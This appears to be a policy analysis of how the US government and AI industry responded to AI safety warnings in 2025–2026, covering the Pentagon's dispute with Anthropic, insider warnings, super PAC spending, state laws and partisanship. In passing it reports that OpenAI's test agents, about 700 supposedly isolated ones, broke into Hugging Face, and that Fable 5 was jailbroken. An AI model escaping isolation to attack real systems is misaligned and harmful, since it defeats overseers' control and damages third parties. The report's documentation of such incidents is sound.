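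It was also unclear what Anthropic had done wrong. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that the company failed to "honor" the June executive order, which was voluntary. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. One source close to the administration thought an "attitude fix" might resolve the matter, but that doesn't give other developers a standard they could follow.

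### The Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk

The suspicion that officials were retaliating comes from an earlier dispute. In July 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply the Pentagon with up to $200 million worth of AI. The company's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

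The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon by email that Claude's training and testing showed it was not safe for either use. A mistake by an autonomous weapon could be grave, and Claude could not yet do the work reliably. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to the armed forces or as indispensable to them.

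Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally determined that it was a supply chain risk. No American company had been given that label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

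The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The Pentagon had backed away from its claim that the company could tamper with Claude through a back door, leaving only the argument that officials could not "trust" a company that criticised them in the press. Lin also pointed out that officials had continued negotiating a contract with the company they portrayed as a saboteur, telling it "we are very close here".

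A month later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under a 2018 procurement law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

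The Pentagon used a security power to get fewer limits on a model, though both sides could describe their dispute as one about security. The Pentagon's use of that power is the main objection to counting every security measure as a response to danger. Officials can impose such measures quickly and with little published evidence, and judges are reluctant to second-guess them.

It is less clear whether the June export order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. A White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated. At least six companies had raised concerns with officials, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Both facts suggest a real worry about hacking. But officials also complained that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert they considered a "radical Democrat", and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been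 right to throw the company out. Most likely, the worry was real, but officials were less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with a friendlier company.

Amodei's emails come close to being an insider warning made through official channels. He ran the company that built the model, and he told the company's most powerful customer what the model could not safely do. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal work, which is not among the six responses. An employee at another company might reasonably conclude that saying nothing is safer. The same objection applies to a halt, since a president with the power to stop training could use it against a company he disliked.

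### Insider warnings and official responses, 2023–2026

The table lists six prominent insider warnings and the strongest federal response in roughly the six months after each, whether or not the warning caused it. The last three rows are events that prompted officials to respond without a resignation or an employees' letter.

| Warning or event | Main claim or danger | Official response within about six months | Place on the list |
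|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | AI may become smarter than people and escape their control | Companies' promises in July; Biden's duty to report safety tests in October | Disclosure and testing rules |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Companies hide risks and silence their staff | Senators' questions and a hearing | Dismissal, in effect |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, June 2024 | Very powerful AI is close, and China can steal it | Biden's national-security memorandum in October | Security measures |
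| Letter from more than 1,100 employees, July 2026 | The industry needs tools to slow down | White House accord in September | Voluntary commitments |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies are racing towards AI they cannot control | The same accord | Voluntary commitments, so far |
| David Robinson leaves OpenAI, by early October 2026 | The company's culture is "broken" | No separate response by early December | Dismissal, so far |
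| *No insider:* Anthropic announces Mythos, April 2026 | A model can find and exploit unknown software flaws | Executive Order 14409 in June | **Security measures**, with voluntary testing |
| *No insider:* Amazon reports the Fable 5 jailbreak, June 2026 | The public might get a hacking tool | Export order the next day | **Security measure** in form, release restriction in effect |
| *No insider:* OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents attack real targets during a test | The September accord; California's lawsuit in November | Voluntary commitments, plus a state lawsuit |

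Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Within six months of his speaking out, seven companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release, and Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Other events may also have prompted these steps. ChatGPT had alarmed officials well before Hinton spoke, and thousands of people had already signed the open letter asking for a pause. The Associated Press reported that Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that his deputy chief of staff thought it gave him more to worry about.

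In the "Right to Warn" letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to prevent criticism and to let staff report risks anonymously. One signer, William Saunders, testified in September 2024 at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives", but Congress imposed no duty on anyone. Senator Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill eleven months after the letter, and California's SB 53 protected some safety staff fifteen months after it.

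Aschenbrenner's warning is the only one in the table that was followed by a security measure. In a memorandum of October 2024, Biden made foreign spying on American AI companies a top intelligence priority and told agencies to help the companies defend themselves. This is close to what Aschenbrenner wanted, but Biden had ordered the memorandum in 2023, before Aschenbrenner wrote his essay.

Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so he was unusually well placed to comment on the company's conduct. Digital Market Reports, which reported his departure, also published OpenAI's response that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Officials could check his complaint with ordinary tools such as subpoenas and interviews, but there is no public sign that federal officials have.

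### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in was more alarming than the Fable 5 jailbreak. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Yet the federal government issued no emergency order. One reason may be that the attack was over by the time officials understood it, and there was no new product for them to withdraw. Another possible reason is that export controls did not obviously apply to an American company's tests inside its own systems.

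California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the break-in. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state claimed that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot".

A lawsuit falls outside the six responses but could end up resembling several of them. A settlement might include promises or a duty to report incidents, and a judge could in principle order a company to change how it tests its models. Unlike a review before release, the case concerns what happened inside the company before it had a product to sell. But a suit like this can take years and starts only after the damage is done, so it offers little to people who expect the damage to be irreversible.

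Nothing made public suggests that an insider prompted the suit, but insiders could still matter a great deal to it. If the plaintiff has to prove that harm was foreseeable, an internal warning that executives ignored would be valuable evidence that someone foresaw it, even if the warning had no effect on officials when the employee wrote it.

### What so few cases can show

None of the six insider warnings led to a halt on training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that every warning has the same chance, *p*, of producing a halt, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no halt in *n* cases is

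*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

With six cases, that chance falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 39%. So six failures are compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a halt following more than one warning in three. The cases are also not independent, because the two from June 2024 reached the same officials, as did the three from 2026. If each year counts as one case, *n* is three and the limit rises to 63%.

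The way officials made their decisions is better evidence that a halt was unlikely. None of the administrations involved had clear legal authority to stop training, and Congress never came close to granting it. Those facts would make a halt unlikely even if the table had only one row.

A list of famous warnings probably makes warnings look more effective than they usually are, because people remember the ones that got attention, and attention is part of what moves officials. For example, the list omits Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which would add another row with no binding response. Amodei's emails to the Pentagon would add a row in which the government punished the company.

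The Mythos announcement is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic said publicly that it had built something too dangerous for general release, which is very nearly an insider warning. If it counts as one, it is the only insider warning of 2026 that helped to produce the year's broadest federal security measures. The table lists it as a product launch because the company was also describing a product it planned to offer to selected customers, but a reasonable person could classify it differently.

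In the table, the quickest federal action followed a demonstration of what a particular model could do. The table cannot show that the absence of an insider made any difference, because the two security measures of June 2026 both concerned hacking, while most of the insiders warned about loss of control or careless companies. Separating the effect of who gave the warning from the effect of its subject would require a case in which an insider brought officials evidence of a specific hacking danger, and the table has no such case.

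### No government has halted training

By early December 2026, no government was known to have ordered a halt to the training of frontier models for any reason, including an insider's warning. The strongest actions have applied to finished products. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, restricted ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 over concerns about personal data and children's access. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks and restored it after making changes. Like Anthropic three years later, OpenAI could keep training models throughout.

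The United States has tried to limit AI training in one place, China. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips there, partly to make it harder for Chinese developers to train powerful models. These controls set no level of capability at which training must stop, and Chinese companies have kept training with the chips they can get. Still, the controls show that officials in two administrations were willing to slow AI development when they thought the danger lay in who was building it. Coxon and Hubinger were asking officials to worry about American companies as well.

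## What industry money and lobbying have achieved

When an insider warns that an AI company is dangerous, the company and its investors, suppliers and rivals can give officials their own accounts. They have at least five ways to shape the government's response.

Campaign money is the industry's most visible form of influence. Executives can fund a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Members of Congress deciding whether to act on an insider's warning then have to consider whether a super PAC will spend millions against them.

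Lobbyists can also weaken a bill by changing its text, which attracts much less notice than defeating it. They might replace "must" with "may", or postpone an audit from next year to 2030. Advisers from the industry can make similar changes from inside the government, as David Sacks did when he secured a shorter testing window in Executive Order 14409.

Some executives can go straight to the president. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Trump abandoned the custom of limiting gifts to his inaugural committee, and AI donors were among those offering millions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor of 2025 to the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc., giving $25 million, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Personal liking also affects access. Trump phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang during a stage interview, but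 months earlier White House officials had advised against a meeting with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. One of them told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

Access has limits. Brockman's gift did not stop the administration from pressing OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

The fifth way is to attack the motives of the people giving the warnings. This can work without changing any bill, because an official who thinks a warning is a sales pitch has no reason to check whether it is true.

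### The money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *Fortune*'s *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's figure is higher, at over $180 million, because it counts what AI companies and executives gave, including to groups that do not disclose their donors. Only the first figure measures spending on candidates for Congress, and it excludes Meta's own political groups, which the company set up for state races.

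| Group | Main backers | Aim | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; just over $20 million left after the election |
| Public First | Anthropic, through a linked nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million on a single primary |
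| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers | AI safety rules | $11.7 million raised |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with stakes in many AI companies. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the purpose of Andreessen and Horowitz's group as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who pushed them. Anthropic gave Public First millions on the condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition only partly separates the company from Public First's campaign advertisements, because a grant for one part of an organisation's work makes it easier to raise money for the rest.

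*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates who favour regulation. That figure probably includes much of Public First's spending, so adding it to the $79 million would be a mistake. Some of the donors are insiders, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher who endorsed Sanders's ban.

The largest fight was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, based on federal election filings. Bores lost even though Public First had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, so money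 alone did not decide the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation.

It could still have gained something if it frightened other politicians. $100 million pays for about twelve such campaigns at $8.1 million each, and the House alone has 435 seats, so the strategy works only if many members change their behaviour for fear of being next. The cryptocurrency industry used this approach in 2024. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi that he got involved because he did not want politicians to feel they could say nothing.

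After the primary, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million. Sledge found that 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Some of the remaining money is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules.

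### How the candidates fared

The industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general-election race. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's campaign. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

The safety side also had losses. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with $259,574. In Nebraska, Public First spent $274,485 supporting the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, who kept his seat. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Fortune* tally showing that most Republicans supported by either side in the closest races lost. Democrats did well across the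 country, so it is hard to tell from these results whether voters were judging AI policy.

Claimed win rates are even weaker evidence of what the money achieved. White (2026), who writes Tech Influence Watch, explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that a group can raise its win rate cheaply by giving to candidates who are certain to win. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones, although most of that was crypto money.

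Safety advocates' figures need the same care. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, report that Tomorrow Together, a group that supports rules for AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, which wants such rules. The six wins also show little about the effect of the group's spending unless the races were close. Hiscott and Hendrycks concede that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

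One of the clearest defeats for industry money happened inside OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised the super PAC Leading the Future $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. At the end of September he told staff he had no plans to give the second half, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had pressed him to stop, according to internal messages reported by Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The withheld $25 million was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores and on the whole general election combined. Because OpenAI needs to keep its researchers, they had leverage over Brockman that they lack over a senator.

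Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. As a judgement on elections, that seems fair.

### The charge that the alarm is organised

Sacks, by contrast, has attributed AI alarmism to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Axios reported that, after Coxon's posts spread, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the reaction was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election and to growing competition from open-source AI.

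A political adviser to Trump made a similar case in a memo that circulated in the White House later that month, writing that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how charity can do the most good, and many of its members prioritise AI safety. The adviser named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, likewise reported that Anthropic's allies support organisations that warn about AI.

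The charge combines three claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The first claim, that a well-funded network exists, is true. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that has long supported AI safety groups, has close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic, and Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. She has replied that she does not identify with the term "effective altruism", which addresses her membership of a movement but leaves the question about money unanswered.

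The second claim is that this network directs the warnings. Funding can help explain why a warning spreads, since an advocacy group with paid staff can brief reporters and have a bill ready the same week, but it does not show that anybody told Coxon what to write. He accused Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which would have been odd for Anthropic's allies to arrange while the company was preparing to sell shares. The July letter had signers from competing companies, and the OpenAI staff who objected to Brockman's donation were opposing their own president. The election campaign could explain the timing, as Sacks's side says, but so could the fact that AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer. Payments, or drafts shared among the participants in advance, would be evidence of coordination, but the accusers have not produced any.

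The third claim is that companies want the alarm because it will lead to rules that protect them. This is plausible, and closed developers such as Anthropic would gain if the government restricted the open-weight models that compete with them. But not all the rules Anthropic has supported protect it from competitors. California's SB 53, which it supported, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts nearly every start-up from them.

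Sacks's argument about funding applies even more strongly to his own side. Leading the Future began with about twice the money that safety groups and donors spent in the whole election, and its largest donors have a direct financial interest in light regulation. It is better to treat funding as a reason to check a claim than as a reason to dismiss it, and officials could have checked much of this one by asking companies for their test results.

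### What opponents removed from three state laws

The effects of lobbying are easier to see in state laws than in Congress, because state legislators passed their bills and readers can compare each version of the text with the next.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

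Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, introduced SB 53 in 2025, which relied mainly on disclosure. One version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto. The law requires companies to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out the earlier bill's liability for catastrophic harm and its shutdown requirement.

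New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than a day's sales. The law still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

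Hochul signed about a week after Trump told his attorney general to challenge state AI laws, so she was willing to resist the president even as she made concessions to the companies. Some of the changes may also reflect her wish to match California, since similar rules in two large states are easier to defend than different ones.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. California's legislators had dropped the same idea less than a year earlier. The signing came a month after Bores's defeat, in a race where Leading the Future had shown how much it could spend against someone who promoted such laws.

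In California and New York, opponents removed the provisions most likely to block a model's release and left those that require disclosure. That is a considerable achievement, but employees in California also gained a legal channel for warnings, and officials can now compare those warnings with published safety frameworks.

### Chip makers, investors and developers

Campaign Legal Center groups developers, investors and Nvidia together as "Big AI". That grouping is reasonable for understanding campaign finance, but their interests differ when the government considers a particular response to a warning. The interests listed in the table are mostly inferred from how each makes money.

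| | Halt on training | Security rule | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | **Against:** developers would buy fewer chips | Against export limits; little reason to mind rules on guarding model weights | Useful if it removes state limits on data centres |
| Investors | **Against:** their holdings would lose value | Against rules that reach open-weight models, which many start-ups build on | **In favour:** a start-up cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules |
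| Model developers | Mostly against, though some would accept a slower pace that also binds rivals | In favour of protecting their weights and limiting Chinese rivals' chips; against losing foreign customers | Mostly in favour, but Anthropic has supported state laws |

The categories overlap. Amazon designs AI chips, trains its own models and has invested heavily in Anthropic, so it could have conflicting interests in the same rule.

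Chip exports divide the industry most sharply. Anthropic wants the government to block sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia wants to sell them there. Nvidia got much of what it wanted in December 2025, when Trump decided to allow sales of its H200 chip, and chief executive Jensen Huang's access to Trump very likely helped. This was probably the industry's clearest success with the federal government, but it went against Anthropic's stated position. It also weakened a security measure that officials concerned about China might have wanted to keep.

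Almost no companies would support a halt. Chip makers and investors would both lose money, and even Amodei calls a pause undesirable. An official who tightens chip export controls or security for model weights can count on support from some companies. This makes security measures easier to adopt than a halt, even for an official who is not concerned about China.

### Whether lobbying explains federal inaction

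AI companies do not always get what they ask for from Washington. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all called for slower AI development. Trump refused, and wondered aloud why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies.

Lobbying may still explain the government's response, because Trump could refuse Amodei while doing what much of the industry wanted. Executives' speeches did not always match their companies' political efforts. While Altman was asking for a slower pace, his company's president was still a leading donor to a group fighting regulation, and the bill that Anthropic drafted in October was weaker than one already before the House. Other powerful executives, such as Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, were promoting AI's benefits at the same time.

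But this reply makes the theory much less informative. If every possible outcome has some company or investor behind it, industry influence can "explain" any of them. The reply also gives too little weight to Trump's own views. He had campaigned against Biden's AI rules before most of this money arrived, and he saw the AI boom as his own achievement, so lobbyists did not have to change his mind.

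The companies that oppose federal regulation also opposed state regulation in California and New York, with the same money and often the same arguments, but both states passed laws anyway. One reason may be that opponents have more chances to stop a federal bill, which has to get through committees in both chambers, a Senate that usually needs 60 votes, and the president. As an illustration, if lobbyists had a one-in-five chance of stopping a bill at each point, a bill that had to pass three points would survive 51% of the time (0.8³), and one that had to pass eight would survive 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Lobbyists would then succeed much more often in Washington than in a state capital, even if they were equally skilled in both.

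The same obstacles hinder the industry when it wants Congress to act. Leading the Future's central demand was preemption, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, despite a Republican majority, a sympathetic president and two serious attempts, the first of which ended in the 99–1 vote. Companies have been much better at weakening or delaying rules than at getting Congress to pass the law they want.

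Lobbying therefore explains particular features of the federal response well, such as the 30-day testing window, but it explains the absence of a binding law less well. Trump opposed such a law anyway, and the Senate negotiators disagreed among themselves. Separating these causes would require a president who wanted to regulate frontier AI and an industry that still tried to prevent it. New York came close to that in 2025, and ended up with a law that had smaller fines and no power to block a release.

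## Whether party loyalty fixes the response

When Trump called AI danger a hoax in September 2026, he gave Republicans a way to reject Coxon's warning without examining it. Even without any contact with lobbyists, voters and officials take many of their positions from their party. Psychologists have measured how strong this influence can be, though not on questions about AI.

### When a party's position outweighs the content

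*Party Over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, reported four experiments on students with firm political views. In the first, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives read a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan, which Cohen had written in two versions. The generous plan paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus food stamps, housing and day care. The stringent plan paid $250 a month and stopped for good after 18 months.

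He also varied the parties' positions. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan and supporters | Liberals' average rating | Conservatives' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
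| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberal students liked a harsh welfare plan if Democrats supported it, and conservative students liked a generous one if Republicans did. The second experiment showed that students could tell the plans apart. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31. With labels, they preferred a harsh Democratic plan to a generous Republican one by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as those who knew little.

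In the third experiment, conservatives who saw the labels read the report as closely as those who didn't, so laziness doesn't explain the effect. The fourth experiment suggested that a party's position changed what students assumed about the plan and which moral values they thought it involved.

The students also denied that their party had influenced them. Those in the first experiment rated the details of the plan (5.71) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) as much more important than what a typical Democrat or Republican believes (3.25). But they thought party positions would influence other people, especially their opponents. If officials are like these students, asking them whether party loyalty shaped their response to Coxon would reveal very little.

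These were small groups of students, and Cohen chose most of them for their strong views. Adam Berinsky ran a larger experiment, asking 4,019 American adults about a possible military intervention in South Korea. The parties' positions still mattered more than the content of the policy, but both had an effect. Support for the intervention rose by 12% to 22% when both parties' positions changed from opposition to support. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties moved support by 5% to 12%.

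Nobody seems to have run an experiment like this on AI safety, for example by telling a random half of a sample of Republicans that Trump calls the danger a hoax.

### What the "hoax" posts could do

In a post that Solender reproduced, Trump wrote that an AI takeover was "a HOAX, no different from" the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Basu reported that Trump also grouped it with climate change as a hoax and accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

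Cohen expected a party's signal to work best when people can interpret the subject in more than one way and think their party has a stake in it. AI danger meets the first condition, because very few people can judge for themselves whether a company controls its models. Trump's posts supplied the second. A Republican who accepts the comparison can agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and still see the break-in as a marketing stunt, just as Cohen's students saw different facts in the same plan.

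Americans can divide sharply by party over a risk, as they have over climate change. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called it a major threat to the country.

The parties are far less divided on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Interviewers asked the questions between 24 and 28 September, at least ten days after Trump's posts. They found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Despite the 22-point gap, a majority of Republicans still disagreed with the president. Without results for the same question from early September, nobody can say whether his posts changed Republicans' views.

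Republicans were also hearing from people close to Trump that AI companies could slow down or stop without new rules. Vice President JD Vance said on a podcast that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop instead of asking for regulation. David Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they were free to slow down and should not demand new rules as a condition. A loyal Republican could therefore believe Coxon's warning and still oppose a law.

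*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares survey answers from 2022 and 2023. Democratic and Republican officials held fairly similar views of AI's effects but divided more over what government should do. Most of the Republican officials still supported regulation by 2023. Party loyalty may therefore limit which responses officials will consider more than it stops them from believing a warning.

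### Republicans who disagree with Trump

Some prominent Republicans openly rejected the hoax claim. Senator Josh Hawley wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders both spoke at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Senator Thom Tillis also objected to the word "hoax", according to Roll Call, though he retires in January.

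Two Republicans in close Senate races also distanced themselves from Trump's AI stance. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quoted Susan Collins of Maine on balancing AI's promise with its risks. Mike Rogers of Michigan went further and said that "we must slow down development of AI". In October Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

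The members of this group don't agree on a remedy. Hawley wants compulsory testing, Tillis wants companies to write the first rules, and Collins named no policy in the remark quoted. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, the day after Trump's posts.

One of Cohen's results suggests that these Republicans could have more influence than their numbers alone would give them. Students rated a plan higher when it went against what they expected of its supporters. When Republicans backed the plan, liberal and conservative students together gave the generous version an average rating of 4.94 and the stringent version 3.70. Cohen had not predicted this and could only suggest reasons, such as people trusting a speaker who argues against his apparent bias. If the result carries over to AI, Hawley would be a better advocate for a testing law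 than Sanders, at least among people who don't already agree with either.

### Democrats who disagree with one another

Democrats mostly agree that the government should regulate frontier AI, but since June they have argued about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. The argument started with a proposal from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Yet by September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was citing Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing about AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

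Trahan moved towards the critics in November with a revised bill. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it sets minimum federal rules that states can exceed and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. That should make it easier for Democrats to unite, but it may lose Republican votes, because many Republicans and companies wanted preemption of state laws in return for accepting federal rules. Democrats also have more to protect than they did in June, because California has now proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

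Democrats also disagree about the main tool. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two plans from the same day in October, a House Democrat's draft to help people sue developers and Cantwell's framework for catastrophic risks. After the election, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) predicted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party would fracture because very different kinds of Democrats had won.

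### A bill with sponsors from both parties

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a useful test of how much party matters because it has sponsors from both parties. Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two fellow Republicans, Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu led the House version.

The bill would forbid companies to punish employees who report certain AI dangers to the government, to Congress or inside the company. It covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety even if nobody has broken a law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the gap this addresses: ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, but much of what AI employees fear is legal. The paper also recounts that Daniel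 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In August 2026 they still counted whistleblower protection among Congress's "current proposals", and neither chamber appears to have passed the bill since. Like Warner's and Sanders's bills, it will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

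AI insiders still need protection. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The act might help people in that position, but its protection for reports to officials would not clearly cover seven posts on X.

Party loyalty is a poor explanation for this delay. The bill requires far less of companies than a testing law does, and senators from both parties sponsored it, yet it had not become law nineteen months after its introduction. A bill can stall without strong opposition simply because congressional leaders give the time to other business.

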